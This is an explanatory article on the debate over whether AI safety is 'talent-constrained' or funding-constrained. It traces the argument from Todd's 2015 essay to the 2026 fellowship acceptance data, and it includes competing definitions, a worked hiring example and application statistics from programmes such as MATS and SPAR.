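# What "talent-constrained" means in debates about funding AI safety

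## Where did the talent-versus-money debate in AI safety come from?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, through technical research and work on law and policy. People who fund, staff or advise that work often call it "talent-constrained", meaning that it lacks people more than it lacks money. A "funding-constrained" group, by contrast, could do more good immediately with more money. Much of the argument over the two terms began in the effective altruism community around 2015, when large donors had started to take an interest in AI safety but very few people worked on it.

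### The organisations involved

Effective altruism is a small movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that it had about 7,400 active members. They support several causes, including global health, farm animal welfare and reducing risks from AI, so a claim from those years that "the community" needs people may be as much about malaria charities as about AI safety.

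80,000 Hours is a careers organisation within that community. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011 and named it after the number of working hours in a typical career. It gives free advice, runs a job board and introduces candidates to employers. 80,000 Hours says it has ranked AI first among global problems since 2016. In 2025 it turned most of its effort to AI.

The main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion and has supported AI safety since 2015. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, estimates that it supplies well over half of the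 field's philanthropic money. It is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so the same donor funds many of the field's employers and much of the careers advice that job seekers read.

In 2014, AI safety had essentially two employers, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) found that they did almost all of the work, on $1.75 million between them. Companies that build AI then set up safety teams. Google DeepMind's team had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers at the end of 2016. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advertised several kinds of job on that team's successor, in San Francisco and London.

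Many newcomers now enter through a fellowship, a selective, months-long programme of supervised AI safety work. MATS and Astra are two of the better-known ones. By Zurek's count, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet she expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026. Fellowships did not exist at that scale when the debate started.

### Earning to give and direct work

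People who want to help with a problem can work on it themselves, which this debate calls direct work, or they can earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* acknowledges that the organization became known for the idea. One of its standard examples, in *Why and how to earn to give*, is a Google engineer who earned $250,000 and gave away half. That donation would have covered the salaries of nearly two non-profit chief executives, at about $65,000 each.

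Whether funding two salaries does more good than adding one worker depends on whether there is anyone to hire. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for twelve months without finding a suitable recruit. The other has under $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has had to turn away several good applicants. The first would gain little from another donation, and the second little from another applicant. Anyone choosing between earning money to donate and working in the field therefore has to ask which kind of organisation is typical of the cause, so a question about one person's career became a question about what the whole field lacks.

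In its early years, 80,000 Hours leaned towards money, at least in public. By July 2015 MacAskill regretted this. In a piece for 80,000 Hours, he polled three colleagues and himself on what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should earn to give in the long term. The answers ranged from 10% to 20%. One of his reasons for the low figure was that effective altruist organisations generally reported being "more talent-constrained than money-constrained". Another was that AI research, "an extremely niche area" only a couple of years earlier, had gained donors such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. He also cautioned, as later users of the phrase often did not, that the condition might be temporary, since very small fields such as AI safety could start new activities that would absorb far more money.

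In an August 2015 forum post, *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give*, Hurford instead proposed a share closer to 50%, perhaps as high as 80%. The evidence for MacAskill's view was also weaker than his wording suggested. His follow-up post, *Should you switch away from earning to give?*, reported an informal 80,000 Hours survey at a community conference. On average, the organisations surveyed said they were only slightly more short of people than of money.

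### Todd's article of November 2015

On 27 November 2015, Todd published the essay that set the terms of the debate, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He defined a talent gap as a case where the main obstacle is finding people with a specific skill set. He also gave a more exact test, under which a cause is constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. Because the test compares workers with donations, a cause can pass it and still have good uses for money. Todd said that many causes were short of both talent and money.

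Todd's argument began with a suspicion of selection bias. Effective altruism had grown out of the question of how to spend money well, and its best-known organisation, GiveWell, looked for charities that could absorb large donations. Advocates of earning to give then cited one such charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, which needed only a couple of staff to spend millions, as proof that the world needed donors. Todd replied that one could pick an organisation with plenty of money and hard-to-fill posts, such as GiveWell itself, and prove the opposite.

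Todd also argued that most of the causes the community already favoured were shorter of people than of money, the main exception being campaigns against factory farming. He expected the gap to widen over the next two to five years. Young people who had chosen to earn to give were about to reach their high-earning years, and he expected their donations to rise about tenfold. Open Philanthropy was giving tens of millions of dollars a year out of a fortune that might come to $8 billion. At a 5% return, it would have to give $400 million a year to stop the fortune growing, and another $200 million a year to use it up in forty years. Todd saw nothing that would increase the supply of people as strongly. He wrote that money moves quickly once someone spots a gap, while trusted teams take years to build.

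Todd concluded that fewer readers should earn to give and more should do direct work. He still recommended earning to give for some people, including those with an unusually good fit for a very lucrative career and those unsure which cause to back. He also conceded that advice about talent gaps cannot be the same for everyone, because only people with the right skill can fill a talent gap, whereas anybody's money can fill a funding gap.

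AI safety was one of Todd's examples. The Future of Humanity Institute and a sister centre at Cambridge had just won large academic grants and, he thought, might fail to fill all their positions. Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which Todd said was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. He knew of other rich donors who wanted to pay safety researchers, but he doubted that enough researchers existed. He argued that higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. A long footnote added that outsiders can hardly tell from day to day whether this research is going well, so a donor who hires computer scientists indifferent to the problem has no good way to keep them working on it.

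Open Philanthropy's own account of the episode only partly supports the example. According to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), nearly 300 applicants competed for about $6 million of Musk's gift, and the good proposals would have cost more than that in total. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the competition could fund all the proposals the review panel rated strongest, and 37 projects received money. Before the extra grant, then, this part of AI safety was short of funds. That such a modest sum was enough does support Todd's view that the pool was shallow, and Open Philanthropy did find fewer very strong proposals than it had been led to expect. But it also suspected that small budgets had helped to drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions. The competition mostly tested how many academics would propose a project, and the article conflated this with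 how many people an institute could recruit.

The essay's headline also didn't match its definition. The definition requires a named skill, and Todd did list specific needs: AI safety researchers, and managers and operations staff for research institutes. But the title refers to talent in general, and many readers remembered the title. 80,000 Hours first tried to clear up the confusion in 2018, in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*. In April 2019, it added a correction at the top of the original article, saying that the term had caused confusion and that it is "much more useful to talk about specific skills and abilities". It also warned that the page may mislead anyone who reads it without the later clarification, but left the original argument in place below the note.

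### Money that grew faster than staff

Todd's forecast about his largest donor soon came true. Open Philanthropy's grants across all causes rose from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to $200–300 million by 2017, according to figures 80,000 Hours gathered later. The number of people did not keep pace. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd guessed that the community had been growing by about 30% a year, or threefold in four years, though he admitted that the data were poor. He said that billions of dollars had become available while the number of people able to use them had not risen tenfold, a mismatch he called an overhang.

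80,000 Hours' later review illustrates the size of the effect with invented but plausible numbers. In its example, the community had $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, and donors wanted to employ 30% of them at $100,000 a year each. Their salaries would total $75 million a year. The $10 billion could yield $200 million a year indefinitely, leaving $125 million a year with nobody to spend it on.

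AI safety was a small part of this, and actual spending on it rose more gradually. AI Impacts estimated $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. These figures are rough, and they overstate the growth in the number of researchers, because several left non-profits for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where each cost far more to employ. AI Impacts also expected the new university centres to spend less than they could in 2017 if hiring went slowly. In this early shortage, more employers with more money were competing for the same few people.

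Todd argued in 2020 that money could not simply buy more researchers, partly because of motive. Funders believed that researchers who cared about the problem chose better topics than those who merely found it interesting, and a salary cannot make a person care. Pay was also hard to raise. Universities have fixed pay scales, and a non-profit that offers a recruit three times what its current staff earn will have to raise everyone's pay or face resentment. Donors funded courses and fellowships to bring in new people, but these take years to work. In the meantime, money made some kinds of worker more valuable, especially grantmakers, who find and assess projects for a funder, and managers who could train recruits.

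By then Todd no longer thought the main problem was a general shortage of able people. He said the community had first needed money, then promising people of any kind, and then specific skills and the capacity to assess, train and manage newcomers. He thought a graduate without special training might find it slightly harder to get a job in 2020 than in 2016, when there was less competition for junior posts.

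### The puzzle in 2026

80,000 Hours (2026) still encourages people to enter the field, partly because "only a few thousand people work on it", compared with millions on conventional social issues. Many people have responded. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on 25 interviews with career changers and people on the hiring side, reports that single openings attract hundreds of applications, and that one organisation received 670 for a special projects post. Some positions still stay empty for months, even though many in the field believe they have little time before AI becomes dangerous. Zurek heard similar accounts of generalist jobs such as operations, where hundreds apply but employers consider almost none of them suitable.

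## What can "talent-constrained" mean?

Writers have used "talent-constrained" to mean that an employer with an empty post lacks applicants, applicants with one rare skill, experienced candidates, or the staff time to interview and train people. Todd's 2015 essay had spread the idea of talent gaps, and in November 2018 he tried to set out what the term did and did not imply.

### Todd's nine misconceptions

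Todd's clarification for 80,000 Hours admitted that the organisation was partly to blame for the growing confusion. It went through nine common mistakes, and the corrections were roughly these:

1. A field rarely lacks talent in general. It lacks people with specific skills.
2. Shortages come in degrees. A field that badly needs one skill can usually still use donations and other kinds of help.
3. A shortage of skills and a shortage of money are not opposites.
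4. Needs differ between problems. Global health, for instance, was much shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks.
5. The shortage extends beyond effective altruist non-profits. Universities, governments and companies also have valuable roles, and could take on far more people.
6. An employer can value its recent recruits highly without making further hiring its priority, because each search is slow, costly and risky.
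7. A shortage does not make the jobs easy to get.
8. Higher salaries do not always end a shortage.
9. Shortages can change fast. Some posts that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart.

The first correction matters most, and Todd illustrated it with AI safety. The field needed machine-learning researchers who understood the safety problem, above all those capable of field-defining work. It needed operations staff able to run an academic institute or a non-profit of fewer than 50 people. It also needed researchers who could clarify confused questions of strategy and policy, and people with the expertise and standing to take influential government jobs. Few people fit any of these descriptions, and Todd thought this was often why the gap existed. He wrote that a talent gap "may be evidence that most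 people can't easily contribute", though many readers had assumed the opposite.

Arithmetic supports the seventh correction. Todd estimated that 1–10% of applicants succeed in a typical hiring process. An organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3–30% and turn most applicants away.

Todd wanted writers to name the specific bottleneck they meant, such as management, political influence or new ideas, and said 80,000 Hours would try to replace "talent constraints" with something more specific. *The career and the community* (2019), an essay by someone working in AI safety, objected that "skills-constrained" could mislead in much the same way. People's influence often depends on their contacts and credentials as well as their skills. The essay's example was CSET, a think tank whose team had excellent networks and understood US politics. A reader who hears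 only about a skill gap may neglect these other assets.

The same essay distinguished present shortages from those expected in ten or twenty years. If a field expects to lack experienced people in fifteen years, it already lacks ways of producing them. Todd had made a related point under his ninth heading. Employers tend to describe their needs over the next year or so, while someone choosing which skills to build is planning for the next five to twenty. An employer's accurate report of its current needs can therefore be poor evidence about which skills a student should build.

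### Two competing definitions

Todd's list also included a definition that 80,000 Hours and other organisations sometimes used. Under this definition, an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. This compares the person's work with what they could earn elsewhere and donate, whereas Todd's 2015 test used a donation equal to the worker's salary.

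The definition helps one person choose between two options, assuming they can get the job. It doesn't explain why the job is hard to fill, or require that it be. Suppose a post produces work worth $200,000 a year to the organisation, and the person with the offer could otherwise donate $50,000. On the plainest reading, the organisation is talent-constrained whether that person was the only suitable candidate or one of fifty. But the definition doesn't settle whether to count all of a recruit's work or only the difference between it and the next candidate's. If only the difference counts, an organisation with fifty equally good candidates would not be talent-constrained. *The career and the community* raised this issue when it asked how much worse the sixth-best applicant to Open Philanthropy was than the fifth.

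Todd acknowledged another flaw in a footnote. One organisation needs a chief operating officer, and the best candidates could earn a great deal in business. Another needs a lead community organiser, whose skills earn little in the private sector. Neither organisation is very short of money, and each hire would add the same value. With invented figures, say that value is $300,000 a year, the operating officer could otherwise donate $250,000, and the organiser could donate $10,000. Taking the job is then worth $50,000 more than donating for the operating officer and $290,000 more for the organiser. The second organisation therefore looks far more talent-constrained, but only because its candidates could earn less elsewhere.

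Jon Behar proposed an alternative definition, based on labour economics, in a May 2019 Effective Altruism Forum post. He called an organisation talent-constrained when it lacks the people it needs, or cannot hire them reasonably easily, "despite offering competitive compensation". He objected that the 80,000 Hours definition was imprecise and did not match what people imagine when they hear the phrase. They picture an organisation without the staff it needs, rather than one whose supporters would be worth more as employees than as donors.

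The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a charity offers $60,000 to engineers who could earn $150,000 elsewhere, and nobody accepts. If an engineer's work would be worth more to the charity than an engineer's donations, the charity is talent-constrained by the 80,000 Hours definition. It is not talent-constrained by Behar's definition, at least until it pays more, and if it cannot afford to pay more, its real shortage is money. Behar's definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it needs a benchmark for competitive pay. He suggested comparing salaries with those in business, at other non-profits and at other effective altruist organisations, but the same offer could be competitive by one of these standards and poor by another. His definition also doesn't identify why an employer that pays well still fails to hire, which may be because nobody applies, nobody has the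 skill, or its staff have no time to interview.

### Why talent and money are not opposites

When Todd wrote his list, several organisations in a recent 80,000 Hours survey had reported that neither money nor hiring was holding them back. They might have been short of management time or unsure what to do next. An organisation can also be short of both money and talent. Todd's example was a group with a simple plan that it could expand almost indefinitely, but only by hiring many expensive people with a rare skill that is difficult to measure. Either more money or more candidates would help this group.

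Shortages of money and talent affect each other. An organisation that receives a large grant can afford more staff, so finding people becomes a bigger part of its problem. Behar thought Todd's wording understated how often a lack of money for salaries causes a lack of staff. In such cases, a donor could relieve what looks like a talent shortage.

*Constraints on effective altruism* calls an organisation "more talent constrained" if access to skilled labour is the main limit on its work, and "more funding constrained" if money is. It places most organisations somewhere on a spectrum between the two. The spectrum shows that these constraints are matters of degree, but it has no place for Todd's organisations that lack both talent and money, or neither. Two separate scales work better, one for how much more an organisation could do with extra money and one for how much more it could do with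 extra suitable people.

Even then, "talent-constrained" is not used in the same way as "funding-constrained". In October 2018, a month before Todd's list, 80,000 Hours published a forum post about effective altruism (EA) organisations, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value…* (2018). It tried to explain why organisations that valued their staff so highly were hiring slowly and rejecting people who seemed qualified. One commenter pointed out that organisations were calling themselves talent-constrained while unable to use talented people who had already applied, although it would be odd to call an organisation funding-constrained if it could not use more funding. The commenter thought "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck" would be more accurate.

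The post itself conceded much of this. The organisations it discussed all had fewer than 30 staff, and a group that small can add only a few people a year before it becomes hard to run. An organisation could therefore be talent-constrained and still set a high bar for every recruit. 80,000 Hours added that an organisation reporting a talent constraint was not necessarily about to hire many people.

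### One organisation and the whole field

One employer can be talent-constrained when the field as a whole is not. A think tank may struggle to hire because it pays badly, or because a job requires living in Washington, while similar employers hire easily. Conversely, every existing organisation may be fully staffed while the problem still needs many more people, who would have to found new organisations or work in government and industry.

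Much of the recent argument over whether there is a shortage depends on this difference. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, reported applying for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism in general. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied that even if the movement was not talent-constrained, the problems it wanted to solve were, and that nearly all the jobs that could help were outside effective altruist organisations. Both could be right, because Ball was describing competition for particular vacancies and Barnes was describing how much work remained to be done.

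Nick (2026) raised the question again the following February in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asking how the call for more people fitted with so much competition for each job. Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that a problem could need more people without organisations having enough managers to absorb them. Nick concluded that the bottleneck was therefore not simply talent, and that funders should put more effort into middle management and training.

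### Four readings

Other labour markets have similarly ambiguous terms. *Skills Gaps* (Donovan, Stoll and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Congress, found that people apply the label "skills gap" to several different conditions. It also found that unfilled jobs are hard to attribute to a shortage of skills, because there are often many other plausible explanations, including low wages and poor working conditions. In AI safety, people use "talent-constrained" to make at least four different claims.

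An applicant shortage means that too few people apply for the open roles. In the discussion under Ball's post, an 80,000 Hours staff member said she would bet that many valuable jobs get few or no applications from the forum's readers, though she had no figures. A skill mismatch means that many people apply but few have the skills the roles need. Todd's 2018 examples from AI safety fit this reading.

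A senior shortage means that roles for experienced people stay empty while employers can fill junior ones. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours post of October 2018 argued that only senior roles fitted the ordinary sense of "talent-constrained". In the commenter's view, organisations would take almost everyone who could already run a research group or manage operations, but would never have enough junior places for all the able people who wanted them.

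The remaining claim is that organisations have too little capacity to vet and train newcomers. Vetting capacity is the staff time and judgement available to assess applicants or project proposals. Training capacity is the number of newcomers whom existing staff can supervise and develop. Funders, like employers, can run short of vetting capacity. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, its main donor, to AI grants in 2026, and was looking for more people to choose the projects.

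These claims can all be true at once, each for different jobs. Zurek concluded in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that the field is short of talent in many ways, and that the reasons vary by type of role.

### An example with ten posts

Suppose an organisation has money for ten posts and has filled two. Any of the following five cases could explain the eight vacancies. In each case, there is plenty of everything the description doesn't mention.

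- Case A, applicant shortage: 20 people apply, and 1 in 10 is suitable.
- Case B, skill mismatch: 400 people apply, and 1 in 200 has the necessary skill.
- Case C, senior shortage: eight of the posts are senior. Of 400 applicants, 40 suit the two junior posts and none suits a senior one.
- Case D, vetting capacity: 400 people apply and 40 are suitable, but staff have time to assess only 20, whom they pick at random. On average they find two suitable people.
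- Case E, training capacity: 400 people apply and 40 are suitable, but the supervisors can take only two newcomers.

The table shows how many posts are filled after each of the following changes, made one at a time. The organisation could attract 100 more applicants with the same mix of abilities, or double the number of people it can assess. It could gain one more experienced person, who either fills a senior post or supervises two newcomers. A supervisor does not count towards the ten posts. A donor could also give the organisation more money for the same posts at the same pay. Where chance affects the result, the table gives an average.

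| Case | At the start | 100 more applicants | Twice the assessments | One more experienced person | More money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: applicant shortage | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: skill mismatch | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: senior shortage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D: vetting capacity | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E: training capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

This pattern arises because the number of posts filled is the smallest of three numbers: the posts the organisation can pay for, the suitable people it finds, and the newcomers it can supervise. In case A, it assesses 20 people and one in ten is suitable, so it finds two. That is far fewer than the ten funded posts, so extra money or supervision makes no difference. Another 100 applicants would bring the suitable total to 12, and the ten posts would become the limit. In case C, these limits apply separately to senior and junior posts,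 so the organisation fills none of the eight senior posts and both junior ones.

Cases A and B show that recruiting more widely and training people are different remedies, although they are often treated as one. Filling the eight vacancies through general outreach would take 80 more applicants in case A and 1,600 in case B. In either case, the organisation could fill every post without attracting anyone new if a course gave eight of the rejected applicants what they lacked. Outreach aimed only at people who already have the rare skill would also help in case B, but someone would first have to identify that skill.

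In case D, more applications can do harm. If another 100 people apply and none of them is suitable, the 20 random assessments will find an average of 1.6 suitable people instead of two. If 200 of the unsuitable applicants stay away instead, the same 20 assessments will find an average of four. Real employers do better than random choice because they read application forms before deciding whom to test. But reading forms takes time too, and employers who choose poorly from them will miss good candidates.

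All five cases count as talent-constrained under both definitions. The organisation already has money for eight empty posts, so anyone who could fill one would contribute more by doing so than by donating, which satisfies the 80,000 Hours definition. If the pay is competitive, the organisation also meets Behar's definition, because it cannot hire easily in any of the cases. But the change that fills every post in case A fills none in C, D or E.

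In practice, limits are less sharp than in these cases. Money can pay for a recruiter or a training course, which is one reason extra donations usually retain some value. Removing one limit can also expose another. If the organisation in case A could supervise only five newcomers, it would fill just five posts even with 100 more applicants.

One shortage can also look like another. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more, and that organisations respond by hiring only people who need very little supervision. An employer in case E that does this will reject most of its 40 suitable applicants for lacking independence. To an outsider, this looks like case B, where hundreds apply but hardly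 anyone meets the requirements, although the original shortage was of supervisors.

The extra experienced person in cases C and E might be a senior researcher who leaves another AI safety organisation. That organisation would then have a vacancy, and the field as a whole may have gained nothing.

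## Are there too few applicants?

In 2026, the AI safety programmes that publish figures have more applicants than they can accept. Well-known fellowships turn away more than nine in ten applicants, and applications to one large programme more than doubled in six months. A shortage of applicants is still plausible for a few kinds of work, such as AI security and some government posts, but there is little data on those.

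### Zurek's review

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the broadest summary of the evidence, estimates that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and reports that a few receive thousands of applications per cohort. Zurek also identified 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy work, most of which had plenty of applicants.

Zurek compiled the review in late April 2026. She collected every post and document she could find from roughly the previous three years and left out those that seemed redundant, unreliable or outdated. The material was scattered across forums, newsletters and personal blogs, so she published the list of sources separately, as *Hiring landscape in AI safety*. She also drew on conversations with people in the field and on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff.

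She acknowledges that much of her material comes from a few prolific sources, mainly MATS and, on grantmaking, Coefficient Giving staff. She also says that she had been involved in AI safety for only four months, though more experienced people gave her feedback, and that she found almost nothing public about what governance organisations need. The fellowship figures are especially hard to check because they come from her own research, which she had not yet published. She also didn't say how many fellowships she meant by "many", so 3% may not be the average for the field.

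### Figures from the programmes

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the most detailed comparison. For the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model did the first screening and rejected only about a tenth of applicants. Most of the rest dropped out later, when MATS scored their skills and mentors made their choices.

That analysis is unsigned and appears outside the fellowship's main website. Its intermediate figures are also uncertain, because it reports 804 people reaching the third stage, while MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, from the same set of analyses, reports 1,059. But the number of offers fits the 120 places listed on the fellowship's own page, MATS's *Summer 2026*.

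Applications to MATS have grown faster than the number of places. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* records 1,296 completed applications for the ninth cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, which ran in summer 2026. The tenth was the first cohort with a central review of applications, which may have affected how many people finished the form. Places rose only from 98 in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*) to 120 a year later.

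Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London for about 25 people, says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1–5%. SPAR, a much larger research programme run by the non-profit Kairos, is less selective. Kairos reported 6,000 applications for a round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or at least 8%. Many of the additional applications were weak, but Kairos said the number of strong ones had also grown, though more slowly. It planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November, partly because it had so many highly qualified applicants.

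### Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

Employers in the wider effective altruism community had plenty of applicants well before the recent surge. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy advertised for generalist research analysts to work across its causes, not just on AI safety. Nearly everyone who reached the final trial spent part of it evaluating the farm animal welfare programme.

Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* reports that more than a hundred applicants to Open Philanthropy had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the mission. Candidates went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview. Muehlhauser singled out the 58 who did best on the tests. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a paid three-month trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, and it hired a fifth person without a trial because their tests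 were so good.

Muehlhauser concluded that the talent pool was strong but Open Philanthropy's ability to assess and use it was weak. Staff usually couldn't tell whether someone suited the job until about two months into the trial. Much of the work was new to the organisation, so it had few training materials and no finished examples to show people. He suspected that several people it turned down could have excelled there later.

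The next round was smaller. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Open Philanthropy was again hiring research analysts but had not advertised the round publicly and was not taking new applications. An employer short of applicants would be unlikely to do that.

### Why applications overstate the supply of people

Low acceptance rates make the field look more crowded than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places, every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants. But there are 300 places in total, so if nobody takes more than one, 30% of the applicants get in.

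Real applicants do apply widely. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged several fellowship applications from one season. The MATS application alone took 22 hours, but yeedrag advised others to put effort into its general form, because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can largely reuse their answers. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) draws on rejection letters that its author and colleagues received from 20 organisations. Almost all of the letters encouraged people to reapply.

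About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants in MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* had applied to an earlier cohort, so adding up several years of applications would count them more than once.

Applications can multiply within a single programme too. SPAR's *Advice for applying* urges people to apply to several projects, each with its own mentor. In autumn 2025, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. The second group may have been stronger or more determined, but applying to more projects can greatly raise an applicant's chance of a place even without those advantages. Someone who applies to eight projects, with an independent 5% chance at each, has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one place. Mentors could therefore reject 95% of these applications while about a third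 of the applicants got in.

If programmes accepted 3% of applications, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows Zurek expects would imply roughly 67,000 to 83,000 applications. The real total is probably lower, since large programmes such as SPAR accept a higher share. But even an accurate total wouldn't measure how many people want to work in the field.

AI writing tools probably inflate the numbers further by making each extra application easier to write, though it isn't clear by how much. Kairos doesn't attribute its weaker applications to AI, and says many applicants became interested because of recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

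Visa requirements can also make it hard for applicants to take a job. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, about 40% of all applicants, and 30% of the 58 who did best on the tests, needed a visa to work in the United States. Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation found such visas fairly difficult to get at the time.

Still, double counting alone doesn't explain the large number of applicants. The MATS analysis counted each person once, and the summer cohort had more than 17 applicants for every offer, though many of them were presumably also competing for places elsewhere.

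### Unfilled places and people who never apply

The best evidence that there are too few applicants is Zurek's finding that many fellowships, including at least a few in governance, accept fewer people than they have room for. But most of those governance programmes had plenty of applications. She suggested that they might have struggled to find people who met the basic requirements. Reviewers may also have missed suitable people, since they have little time for each application when thousands arrive. More applications would help only if they came from better-qualified people.

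An open advertisement can attract many applicants and still miss some of the best candidates. In 2018, Muehlhauser judged that 26% of the 58 top performers (about 15 people) and three of the five people hired might plausibly not have applied without personal encouragement. By "plausibly" he meant a chance of at least 25%, so encouragement may have made the difference for only about four of the 15. None of the 58 came through cold outreach, and about 90% had heard of the job from several sources within Open Philanthropy's existing networks.

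Programmes still worry that good people rule themselves out. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* acknowledges that low acceptance rates can feel demotivating and offers a calculator for deciding whether an application is worth the time. Gen Stream, a London programme for early-career generalists, tells people who are unsure whether they fit to apply anyway. These appeals don't show how many suitable people stay away. But Pivotal also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant. The fellowship already rejects about 97% of applicants and doesn't simply need more applications, so it presumably expects referrals to bring in strong people it would otherwise miss.

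### Which roles might be short of applicants?

The evidence is clearly against a shortage of applicants among newcomers to technical research. MATS also had many applicants for its smaller tracks (subject areas). Applicants could choose more than one track, so some appear in more than one row of this table.

| MATS track, summer 2026 | Applicants | Offers | Share with offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
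| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

The compute infrastructure track had the fewest applicants and also the lowest success rate. This doesn't prove that its applicants were weaker, because the number of offers depends partly on how many mentors each track has. But even this track had no shortage of applicants relative to its places.

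The answer is more mixed in policy. Fellowships have many applicants, but Zurek notes that some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree. Others require living in Washington or Brussels. So an agency could have very few eligible applicants while policy fellowships turn hundreds of people away. Without applicant counts from the agencies, this is only a plausible guess.

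AI security, which includes protecting advanced models from theft, is another possible case. Zurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board required information security skills, yet she found very few programmes that train people for this work. That shows high demand and little specialised training, but it doesn't establish a lack of applicants, because security engineers can move over from other industries without taking an AI safety fellowship. Zurek adds that the need may change as AI models get better at cybersecurity.

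*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* describes a shortage of competent generalists, but generalist jobs such as the special projects role, which received 670 applications, are not short of applicants.

Fieldbuilding is harder to classify. It means recruiting, training and connecting people who might work on AI safety. Zurek wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced candidates outside the AI safety community. One commenter found this astounding, replying that environmental, labour and religious movements have done such work for decades and employ tens of thousands of people in similar roles. Zurek had told another reader that experienced fieldbuilders do exist elsewhere, but that they have no shared professional community and their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. If the commenter is right, employers could find more candidates by approaching people in those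 movements directly, since few of them probably read AI safety job boards.

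## Do applicants lack the skills that open roles need?

Employers in AI safety often say that few applicants have what a job needs. In 2024, technical teams mainly wanted people who could run experiments. In 2026, two organisations that train newcomers argued that the hardest people to find were generalists, such as programme managers and chiefs of staff. There is fairly good evidence that few applicants meet employers' requirements, but weaker evidence that the work depends on all of those requirements, especially field context (working knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organisations and people).

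### How a narrow profile leaves posts empty

Suppose 400 people apply to manage a fellowship, and one in four has the general ability, one in five is strongly committed to reducing risks from AI, and one in ten has field context. If these qualities are unrelated, only two applicants have all three (400 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/10). If the employer stops asking for field context, 20 qualify. In practice, commitment and context tend to go together. If everyone with field context were also committed, ten applicants would have all three.

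Because the applicants are the same 400 people throughout, a skill mismatch can come from the job description as well as from the applicants. Each extra requirement makes it more likely that an employer will reject hundreds of people and still not fill the post.

Some employers may narrow the profile they hire for without meaning to. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people from other industries described vacancies that combined several distinct jobs because an organisation had put its unmet needs into one advertisement. Four said that the field's job terms differed from those used elsewhere, which made advertisements hard for specialists to find or interpret.

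### What technical teams wanted in 2024

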